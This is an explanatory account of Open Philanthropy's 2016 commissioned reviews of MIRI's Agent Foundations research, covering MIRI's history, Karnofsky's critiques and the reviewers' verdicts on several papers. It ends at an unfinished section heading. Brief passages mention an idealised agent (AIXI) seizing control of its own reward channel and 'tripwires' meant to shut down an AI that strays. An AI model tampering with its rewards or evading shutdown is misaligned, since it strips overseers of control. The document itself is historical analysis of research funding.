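# Expert reviews of AI alignment research commissioned by funders, from the 2016 evaluation of MIRI onward

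## MIRI, its funder and the problem of judging long-term research

Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so a funder may wait decades to learn whether its money helped. In the meantime, several funders have asked technical experts to judge the work. In the best-documented case, in 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was then a grantmaker run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of the reviewers were unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, and it made a larger grant in 2017.

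### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a mission to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". For years it did little that a science funder would recognise as research. In its account of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy described the institute's earlier work as writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name the next month.

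MIRI's work changed at about the same time. In November 2012, four people spent a week on problems of logic and probability at what MIRI (2013) later called its first research workshop. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known writer, and Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, who would advise Open Philanthropy on MIRI four years later. In early 2013 the institute decided to concentrate on technical research. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it produced roughly as much public technical work that year as in all previous years combined. This partly reflects how little it had produced before.

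MIRI (2013) justified its focus on mathematics in its strategy for the year by arguing that some of its problems were already precise enough to count as mathematical. It hoped that the remaining philosophical problems would become mathematical too, as the concept of information had through Claude Shannon's work. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, also thought that mathematical work raised the institute's standing. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of the institute's first mathematical result within hours of its release.

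MIRI's work ran on about $2 million a year. In 2015 it spent $1.65 million and took in $1.6 million, and when Open Philanthropy reviewed its finances it held between $2.4 and $2.6 million in reserve. Nate Soares, who had by then succeeded Muehlhauser, said that with $3 to 4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Private donors mattered a great deal at this scale. MIRI (2016) mentioned a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson shortly before the Open Philanthropy grant.

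### Agent Foundations

MIRI called its mathematical research agenda Agent Foundations. It is a set of problems about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, with a case for why solving them would help. All the work reviewed in 2016 belonged to one part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD researchers look for complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making, and leave efficiency for later.

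Yudkowsky had explained the motive in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, using the example of AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Someone who reads the equations, and not just the English around them, can see that AIXI would try to control the channel that delivers its rewards. It might also drop an anvil on its own head, because the equations treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Working on paper can expose faults like these before anyone builds the machine.

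Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. An example is the claim that the digit of pi in the 10^100th decimal place is 7. The definition of pi determines whether this is true, but no computer can get that far. A sensible person would put the probability at one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one accepts and 0 to everything that contradicts it. The claim must therefore get a 1 or a 0, and the theory doesn't help a person who can't tell which.

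A probability of one in ten for the digit being 7 seems easy to defend, but keeping it consistent with the reasoner's other probabilities is hard. The probabilities of the ten possible digits have to sum to 1. If the reasoner later proves that the digit is odd, the probability of 7 should rise to one in five. Other statements of arithmetic are equivalent to the claim about pi but look nothing like it, and the reasoner may have given one of them a probability of one half. Only a reasoner with unlimited computing time could always avoid this mistake. A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify which probabilities are still reasonable when computation is limited, and how they should improve with more of it.

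Reflective reasoning concerns programs that reason about programs like themselves. Suppose that a program takes an action only when it can prove, within some formal system of axioms and rules, that the action is safe. The program could replace itself with an improved successor that follows the same policy. To do so, it must first prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same formal system, this means proving that the system is reliable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system of this kind that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The program therefore cannot produce the general proof it needs, even for an exact copy of itself.

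An AI could verify the reasoning of a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but each generation would then be weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb that extends Gödel's.

These are real mathematical problems that could interest a logician even apart from AI risk. It is much less clear whether the builders of an advanced AI would need the answers, because a system that learns its behaviour from data doesn't generally act on proofs.

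### Karnofsky's criticism and the exchanges that followed

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director and later the head of Open Philanthropy, had been thinking about the institute since before it did much mathematics. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) transcribed, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute, said he wanted safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. He conceded that it was hard to value such tools when nobody knew when they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was "exactly my issue".

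He set out his case at length in May 2012. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and went so far as to argue that withholding money would serve its mission better than donating. He had three main objections to its reasoning:

- The institute wanted a theory of how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for such a design, switching the machine on would end badly with a probability above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
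- The institute had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts to maximise some quantity, and a tool, which works out options and displays them to a user. Google Maps scores routes and leaves the driving to the driver. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like that by default, and to be safer for it.
- The institute's scenario needed many particular things to come true. He put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%, and compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

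He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements, low output per person and no clear measures for holding it to account, and because it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Few of these criticisms concerned the quality of its technical work, since there was so little to examine. He did think that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy.

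Muehlhauser accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism. After reading a draft, he agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never properly answered in writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed his reforms, including a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks on the bank accounts. He said much of the list came from the kind of advice found in a beginners' guide to running nonprofits.

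Yudkowsky responded to the tool argument in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only when stated in English. Written as mathematics, it becomes something like a search for the explanation that best brings the user's beliefs into line with reality, and such a search can go wrong in ways its author never intended. He also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program places orders. He concluded that building a tool would require almost the same specialists as building an agent. This is a fair answer to the charge that the institute's skills would be useless if Karnofsky turned out to be right, but a weaker answer to the charge that theory worked out so far in advance tends to miss its target.

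The two sides met in person in October 2013. Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoctoral researcher there. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky opened by saying that the three of them often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements includes most of what would divide the parties in 2016. Steinhardt held that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that a safe system would have to combine lawful probabilistic reasoning with goals that people could inspect, because past good behaviour guarantees too little. Karnofsky expected many of the hardest problems to be easier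 later, with better AI tools to help, but Yudkowsky feared that by then there might not be time.

They also disagreed about who could do the work. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description would be enough for academics, who are trained to formalise problems. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone.

MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records another conversation, from January 2014. Muehlhauser suggested that they disagreed about what anyone can figure out about the future, and Karnofsky agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad", Karnofsky said, whereas people who simply did good things had a fine record. He was nonetheless becoming more sympathetic to the cause. Asked how much money he would need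 to control before funding work on dangers such as AI, he said it was less than Good Ventures had.

### Why the ordinary signals were weak

A funder who can't judge research directly can usually rely on the judgment of the journals that accepted it, the researchers who cite it and the departments that hired its authors. MIRI could offer little evidence of this kind. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) listed four papers for journals, two published and two still under consideration, and four chapters in one Springer book. Of the five pieces of mathematics that MIRI put forward in 2016, one had appeared in conference proceedings, and the others were two preprints, an unpublished draft and a result that nobody had yet written up. Gowers's comment was useful evidence about only one theorem.

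Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI was outside mainstream academia, that its research often fell within no specific subfield, and that few people clearly had the background to assess it. MIRI also differed from academics in manners and vocabulary. In a January 2014 conversation summarised in MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle to engaging other researchers than the length of the argument. He would have motivated the subject by pointing to badly engineered software in increasingly autonomous systems. Even sympathetic academics had trouble, because they wanted to know what they and their students could do, and MIRI, when planning for 2014, was still writing the technical agenda that would set this out.

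Most of the people who did have the background already had a history with MIRI, including four who took part in the 2016 assessment. Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop. Amodei and Nick Beckstead, who led the 2016 grant investigation, had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach at the 2013 meeting. This history does not prove bias, but the field was so small that Open Philanthropy could hardly find reviewers who knew it well and had no earlier involvement with MIRI.

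HRAD is also about systems that do not exist yet, so its usefulness could not be tested directly until somebody built an advanced AI, with or without its help. Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that the institute find substitutes for such a test, such as stronger endorsements or inventions with commercial value. Those would have shown that its staff were capable, but would have shown very little about whether a theory of logical uncertainty makes a future AI safer.

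### What an expert can be asked to review

How hard a review is depends largely on what the funder asks the expert to judge. A finished result is the easiest, because a specialist in the right branch of mathematics can check the proof, look for earlier work and estimate how hard the result was to prove without having an opinion about the future of AI. A proposal has no results to check yet, so the reviewer has to forecast whether these people will make progress with this plan. To review a whole agenda, the expert has to judge whether it addresses the right problems, which in alignment research depends on how they expect advanced AI to be built. Steinhardt's doubt about logical approaches was an objection to an agenda, so checking proofs could not have confirmed or removed it.

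Reviewers of long-term research have to judge both how far the work has advanced on its own problem and whether solving that problem would reduce the risk. Good work can fail the second test, as a brilliant theorem about the digits of pi may do nothing for the safety of a system trained on data. A clumsy paper may still matter if it is the first attempt at a very important problem. Progress is also hard to judge, because weak researchers and hard problems both lead to few papers. Papers are an especially poor guide to a research direction that has only just begun. MIRI announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016, and Open Philanthropy did not review it thoroughly because there was hardly any work to look at.

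For Agent Foundations it divided the labour, asking outside academics about technical merit only and its own advisers about both progress and relevance.

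## How Open Philanthropy set up the 2016 review

Beckstead ran the investigation with Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. They decided to judge MIRI mainly by reading individual papers closely, and MIRI sent them five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy.

### The five submissions

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that checks mathematical proofs in a system called higher-order logic (HOL). The paper gives the system a limited way to reason about its own proofs.
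- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, defines how the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements should reflect the logical relations between them. It also gives a very slow algorithm that meets the definition.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about learning to predict when the right answers may arrive arbitrarily late, as they do with long computations.
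- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, proposes a way to define good approximations in terms of Bayesian probability.
- The last submission was a new result on "logical induction", which grew out of attempts to combine Garrabrant's two papers.

The HOL paper was about reflective reasoning, and the other four submissions were about logical uncertainty.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff. The larger grant it was considering would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, and it wanted to know whether one more hire would do valuable work. The preference was not strict, since Soares co-wrote two of the five papers, but Yudkowsky co-wrote none. One donor, who later compared charities working on AI risk, thought the request was a mistake. Productive new hires can hide a decline among older staff, and if the older staff would have done more without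 them, judging by the new papers would overstate what the extra money bought. Reviewing five recent results could not have revealed this.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work because Christiano, one of the planned reviewers, might have collaborated on it.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) includes an email to Beckstead with a slightly different list. Soares had counted Garrabrant's two papers as one result, because MIRI was mostly interested in how they related to each other. His fifth choice was a solution to the "grain of truth" problem, which is about players in a game who have to predict one another. He expected it to impress reviewers more than the HOL paper or Kosoy's draft, but Open Philanthropy did not include it in the five it reviewed. Christiano had co-written a paper on reflective oracles, which the solution uses, and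 this may have counted against including it. MIRI later objected that the chosen papers were poorly suited to external review.

### The readers

Four technical advisers served as internal reviewers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher then at Google. Two of them read each of the four written submissions in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Kosoy's draft and Garrabrant's two papers each received two external reviews. The HOL paper received only one, because Open Philanthropy had particular difficulty finding a reviewer with the right background. Soares also counted eight external reviewers, but these reviews total seven, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference in its account.

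The logical induction result had no external review. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential when the external reviews were being arranged. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of the result and each wrote a review. The lack of external review was a serious gap because MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy said it would remain very uncertain about the result until it could examine a written version.

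Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. He focused on whether the agenda would help make advanced AI safer and more reliable. Reading the papers was a poor way to find that out. One internal reviewer noted that the HOL paper alluded only briefly to safety, and another noted that *Inductive Coherence* did not suggest it was about safety.

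Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky to predict what each group of reviewers would say and which results Open Philanthropy should take seriously. He also invited them to tell him if the exercise seemed a waste of time. Asking in advance was a sensible precaution, because MIRI had to commit itself before it knew whether the reviews were favourable.

After the reviews came in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisers spent a day discussing the quality and relevance of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy lists no external reviewers or MIRI staff among the participants. The academics therefore contributed through their written reviews, while the advisers could also argue their case in person to the people deciding on the grant. Beckstead spoke to MIRI separately about its management, staffing and budget.

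### The two questionnaires

The two groups filled in different forms, which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Topic | External reviewers | Internal reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The paper's main questions and conclusions | The same, plus how MIRI connects the work to risks from advanced AI and which obstacle to safe AI it might help overcome |
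| Novelty | Who else works on similar questions, or could; what the conclusions would add to existing knowledge | Optional comments |
| Technical quality | Whether the argument is defensible and uses the right earlier work; how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results | Optional comments, including on difficulty |
| Significance | How much the results reveal about good reasoning "under deductive limitations"; whether the methods could lead to more | Whether the obstacle is real; how far the results address it; whether other approaches or people are better placed; how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to future machine learning systems; how promising it is beside other safety research |
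| Clarity | Whether others could understand the paper and build on it | No question |

External reviewers judged significance by a goal that MIRI had set for itself, a theory of logical uncertainty, which would cover reasoning "under deductive limitations". Beckstead told MIRI in advance that he wanted the academics to judge only what he could expect a qualified computer scientist to know.

He described the internal reviewers' task as judging progress and relevance separately, but the form separated the two less clearly. Only one question, on how far the results would address the obstacle if it were real, was mainly about progress. Most of the others were about relevance, which the form marked as the most important part.

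Both internal reviewers of the HOL paper wrote in the optional space that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. That supports the decision to ask outsiders, but it also means the technical verdict on this paper depended largely on one external reviewer.

Open Philanthropy gave external reviewers a model for answering the question about difficulty. At the easy end, a graduate student in the reviewer's department could make comparable progress in about a month. At the hard end, only a few people in the field could do it in six months. This question is useful to a funder, who knows what a student costs but may not know how to interpret a word like "nontrivial".

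Reviewers did not always answer the question with an estimate. The external reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. Of the two external reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, one left the question blank and the other felt unable to judge. Open Philanthropy later relied on a discussion with its technical advisers to compare MIRI's total output with a graduate student's.

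Difficulty is also a doubtful measure of value in a new field. Yudkowsky had argued before the review that the ideas most useful for a safe AI would probably look simple once found. The form asked separately about novelty and significance, so a reviewer could have praised an easy result, but only if they could see its importance from outside MIRI.

### What became public

Counting the two reviews of the logical induction result, Open Philanthropy received 17 written reviews, of which it published nine.

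| Submission | External reviews | Published | Reviews by advisers or staff | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The nine reviews cover the three papers that MIRI had already made public, and Open Philanthropy removed the reviewers' names. Three of the four advisers agreed to have their reviews published, so the two missing reviews of these papers, both on logical uncertainty, must be by the fourth. Outside readers therefore have only one adviser's opinion on the relevance of each of Garrabrant's papers, although most of what MIRI submitted was about logical uncertainty.

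Open Philanthropy did not publish Dewey's analysis of the agenda with the grant either. It gave only the main conclusions and said it planned to write more about the details later. In 2016, outsiders could therefore check the technical criticism of the three papers fairly well, but they had much less information for assessing the judgment that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk.

### Rival research and personal ties

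The advisers had strong views about what safety research should look like. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that all four co-wrote, proposed research problems for people working with machine learning. MIRI's agenda instead started from ideal reasoners and mathematical logic. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* whose review is public gave, as an example of good research in this area, a fix for a reinforcement learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how well things will go. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it and its advisers intuitively favoured safety research done in close contact with the most advanced AI work.

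Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people build first. Neither disagreement implies bad faith, and experts who shared MIRI's views would have leaned the opposite way. Still, the advisers held positions in the debate they had to judge, and because their reviews are anonymous, outsiders cannot match a reviewer's opinion to the research that reviewer preferred.

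The advisers also did not form their opinions in isolation. One internal review of the HOL paper answers the central question about relevance by agreeing with an article by Christiano. The review refers to him in the third person, so he probably didn't write it, which would mean that two of the four opinions were connected before the day-long meeting began. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better. His earlier collaboration with MIRI could also explain his optimism, and the 2016 review offered no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

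The academics were less involved in the dispute, though not all of them were neutral. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* disclosed that they were working on a related topic, decision-making with limited computation, which they found more interesting.

People in Open Philanthropy's circle also had personal relationships with people in MIRI's, which Open Philanthropy originally disclosed on the grant page. The donor who compared AI charities found the disclosures painful to read, and objected that analysts should not normally live in the same house as the people they assess, or be dating coworkers. The disclosures were gone from the page by April 2024, probably because Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such information in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them "seemed to unnecessarily infringe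 on the privacy of our staff and grantees". Staff who investigate grants must still disclose relevant relationships internally before a grant is approved.

Open Philanthropy did not see such ties as a reason to avoid a grant. In an essay on "hits-based giving", its term for making risky grants in the hope of a few very large successes, it said it did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. It wanted specialists with deep connections in their fields, who were often friends of potential grantees. Excluding friends would have meant losing some of the advice it valued most. It promised to disclose connections to decision-makers, look for opposing views, have key staff understand the main issues themselves, ask how relationships might be distorting its judgment, and consult staff without such ties.

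The 2016 review fulfilled at least two of these promises. Eight academics gave outside opinions, and Dewey spent his 100 hours on the agenda. But Open Philanthropy had asked the academics to leave AI risk out of their reviews. It relied on people already in the small AI safety community to judge whether MIRI's work would make AI safer.

A reviewer with friends at MIRI might also have been too kind to its papers, and one with a competing research programme might have been too harsh. The reviews were mostly sceptical, so favouritism doesn't explain them well. The personal ties are a bigger concern for Open Philanthropy's next decision, when it weighed the reviews against everything else it liked about MIRI and chose to fund it.

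## What the reviewers said about each paper

### Proof-producing reflection

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) got the most favorable of the three public technical reviews. It addresses the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a program from proving that an exact copy of itself is reliable. The program can still prove that a slightly weaker copy is reliable, and the paper implements this kind of trust in real proof-checking software.

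Kumar and others had already proved part of what the paper needed. As MIRI explained in a post about it, anything that HOL can prove is true in every model of HOL, a model being a collection of mathematical objects that obeys the system's rules. This helps only if a model exists, and HOL can't prove by itself that one does, because it would then have proved its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that there is an infinite set of a certain enormous size, known as an inaccessible cardinal, which the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove to exist. Such a set has enough room for a model of HOL. The software can then pass from "HOL proves this statement" to the statement itself.

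Each assumption of this kind adds one step of trust. If the first version of a program assumes three inaccessible cardinals of increasing size, it can approve a second version that assumes two, which can approve a third that assumes one, which can approve a fourth that assumes none. The fourth version can't approve a copy of itself. In general, a system that assumes n + 1 of these cardinals can trust whatever follows from n of them, so a designer who wants a thousand generations can start with a thousand assumptions. Successors still get weaker, but the designer now decides how long that takes. Fallenstein and Kumar's software produces the necessary proofs automatically. They also used an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals to implement "model polymorphism", an earlier idea of Fallenstein's for reasoning about programs that replace themselves.

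In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the external reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work an important milestone. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a tower of layers of any chosen height in a general-purpose proof checker. Specialists already knew that some layering was necessary, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for it in another proof checker, Coq. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with building the working machinery and seeing a possible use for it in self-updating software.

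This reviewer's figure of about 20 qualified people reflects how few people are skilled in both mathematical logic and building software. The reviewer thought universities could train only a few doctoral students a year in both. The time needed to write the code would be easier to predict than the time needed for the conceptual design.

The reviewer also found two important things missing. Fallenstein and Kumar mentioned self-updating software as a motive, but they had not tried their method on any. They had also defined inside HOL what counts as a proof, but it seemed they had not built a program there to read and check one. Self-updating software would need such a program to check the proof that arrives with each update. The reviewer recommended more work, built around a demonstration that programmers who had never used a proof checker would understand.

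Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was already leading a follow-on project with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, but shortcomings in HOL itself had slowed the project.

Both internal reviewers thought the paper made progress on the problem it addressed. One called it a meaningful step forward, and the other thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. They were much less sure that the problem mattered. Both expected future AI systems to reason mostly by trained habits and rules of thumb and to have little use for proofs about themselves. The first rated the work's promise "fairly typical" of safety research, adding that most such research is speculative. The second rated it "less promising than usual", partly because a world with theorem-proving AI was probably further off, which made the work less urgent.

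The second adviser also saw easier ways around the obstacle. An agent could build successors to any finite depth if its designers kept adding axioms, or it could improve one component at a time under weaker guarantees. The first suggestion is close to what Fallenstein and Kumar had done, since a tower with n levels also has finite depth. Soares responded to the second by saying MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He accepted that finite towers helped "in a sense", but he wanted to know why the best theories of reasoning fail when a reasoner thinks about itself.

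Soares said that nobody at MIRI was trying to build AI out of theorem provers. He wanted to nudge the people who verify software towards tools for systems that change themselves. He also argued that rules of thumb won't help a designer if the method they approximate can't work. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that practical systems will run into this problem. Soares himself noted that people more or less trust their own reasoning without a proof, and he agreed with the first adviser that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulty. By this point they mostly agreed about the logic but disagreed about whether studying it would teach anyone to build safer systems.

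### Inductive coherence

The next two papers both try to solve the problem of the distant digit of pi. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from "coherent" probabilities, which respect all the logical relations between statements and so give every theorem a probability of 1. No program can achieve this, but a program can revise its probabilities in rounds so that they approach coherent ones. Abram Demski, a co-author of the paper, had described a program like this in 2012. The weakness of this approach is that it puts almost no limits on the probabilities in earlier rounds. The program could give a theorem a probability of 0.02 for a million rounds, then find the proof and switch to 1.

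Garrabrant and colleagues tried to rule this out by setting conditions on whole sequences of statements. They considered sequences that some program can list quickly, which means that the time it needs to reach the nth statement grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In round n, one looks at the probability of the nth statement. Their definition has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
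- If each statement in a sequence provably implies the next one, the probabilities settle on some value.
- Take three sequences for which one can prove, at every position, that exactly one of the three statements is true. The three probabilities must approach a total of 1.

The third condition matters most. Suppose the first sequence consists of theorems, and the other two repeat a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Exactly one of the three statements is true at each position, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1. The first condition makes the probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so the probability of the nth theorem must approach 1. This is true even when the proof of the nth theorem is far too long for the program to have found it by round n, so the program has to use the pattern in the sequence instead.

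They described an algorithm that satisfies the definition. In round n, it generates about 2^n random programs, runs each for 2^n steps and reads the output as a list of claims. It goes through the lists in order and accepts each claim unless a proof of length at most 2^n shows that it contradicts those already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it is among the accepted claims.

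Checking for contradictions makes this extremely slow. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and their length grows exponentially with n, so the running time is double-exponential in n. Even if proofs used only two symbols, round 5 would require searching about 4 billion strings of length 2^5, and round 10 would require searching about 10^308 strings of length 2^10.

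Neither external reviewer found a fault in the theorems, but both doubted that the definition was worth satisfying. The first saw no reason to care about sequences in which each statement implies the next. This reviewer also pointed out that the paper didn't discuss running time. A more basic problem was that someone making a decision must stop after a small number of rounds and needs to know how close the current probability is to the final one. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could calculate this. The reviewer also found it unclear how to include prior beliefs, or whether the probabilities of statements that the axioms leave undecided would be useful.

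The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed", though they added that others might feel differently. They wanted a natural example in which this algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones do not. They read the paper as an attempt to give each possible value of the digit of pi a probability of about one in ten while keeping the ten possibilities consistent. The definition achieves consistency in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had no reason to expect the one-in-ten answer. Other work by Garrabrant could produce such answers, but the group did not yet know how to combine the two methods.

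In the published internal review of *Inductive Coherence*, the adviser again raised the problem of time, pointing out that the definition allows a program to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. This objection is sound, because a limit puts no constraint on any particular round. A suitable program would still satisfy all three conditions if its first trillion rounds were replaced with random numbers. The definition would therefore guarantee nothing for an AI that must act after a fixed amount of thinking.

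The adviser also argued that weak reasoning is not necessarily dangerous, since a system that misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. They thought research on real systems would give stronger results more easily. For example, if a Go player can reach a winning position in one move, the current position is winning too, so researchers could test whether the estimates of the Go-playing program AlphaGo respect that relation, and whether they do so better as the program gets larger. The adviser placed the paper somewhere between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

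Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress mainly because it was computable, unlike the existing theories of ideal prediction. He agreed that the paper needed a natural example and supplied one. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. Some earlier methods treat the truth of each as an independent chance event, so they give zero probability to all of them being true, and a reasoner using these methods can't take arithmetic as given. A better method should give the whole set a positive probability.

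He also accepted that neither of Garrabrant's papers was particularly compelling alone. He found it interesting that simple methods for respecting logical relations and simple methods for learning observed frequencies did not seem to fit together. *Logical Induction* (2016), which presents the result that grew out of this puzzle, cites both papers as earlier attempts at parts of its task. This is a good reason to have written *Inductive Coherence*, but it does not address the adviser's complaint about systems that have to stop and act.

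### Learning from outcomes that arrive too late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses the other half of the problem, learning frequencies. It uses a framework from machine learning in which a learner makes a series of predictions and can consult a collection of forecasters, or "experts". The goal is a total loss not much greater than the best expert's. The difference between the two losses is the learner's regret, and the usual aim is to make the average regret per prediction fall to zero. With long computations, however, the outcomes take longer and longer to arrive, with no upper limit on the delay.

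The first external reviewer thought it trivial that a learner can fail in these conditions, and gave an example in which the outcome of step n arrives after exp(n) steps, where exp(n) is about 2.718 to the power n. By time T, the learner has received outcomes only for steps up to the natural logarithm of T, so after a billion predictions it has received only 20 outcomes. The reviewer concluded that no learner could work out which expert to trust.

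Long delays can make the learner fail permanently only if the outcomes it is waiting for can differ from the ones it has seen. The number of known outcomes still grows without limit, so if every step resembles every other, like repeated tosses of the same bent coin, those outcomes will eventually be enough to identify the best expert. The paper's internal reviewer tried a similar example in reading notes, with delays that could be exponentially long, and found that average regret still fell to zero, though at the slow rate of 1/log T.

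Garrabrant and colleagues' own example has this feature. A fair coin determines the first outcome, a second coin determines the next ten, a third determines the next hundred, and so on. The learner has to make all hundred predictions about the third coin before it receives the result. The best forecast is always 50%, which loses a quarter of a point per prediction under their scoring rule. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing when a coin falls heads and a full point per prediction when it falls tails.

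The latest coin always accounts for more than nine tenths of the predictions so far, so one lucky toss makes up for all the earlier losses of a gambler who always predicts heads. After heads, this gambler has lost at most a tenth of the possible points, while the sensible forecaster has lost a quarter. Another gambler, who always predicts tails, overtakes everyone in the same way after tails, so no learner can keep up with both gamblers.

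The second external reviewer doubted that this was a reason to abandon the usual measures of success. Whether it is depends on how one averages the regret. The measure in the corrected version of the paper takes the luckiest expert for each possible series of tosses and then averages the regret over all the series. The sensible forecaster does badly by that measure. The reviewer seems to have had in mind a different measure, which compares the learner with the expert that does best on average. The sensible forecaster has no regret by that measure, because it is the best expert.

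Garrabrant and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called EvOp. It compares two experts only on widely spaced predictions, each made after the outcome of the previous one was known. In the coin example, a gambler can then win about once per coin, instead of a hundred times on a single toss. EvOp follows the expert with the best worst-case score against the others. If one expert is Bayes-optimal, meaning nobody could forecast better with the available information, EvOp's predictions approach that expert's. This may take an extremely long time because the predictions can be spaced very far apart, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their time bounds weak "is an understatement".

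### The gaps in Lemma 7

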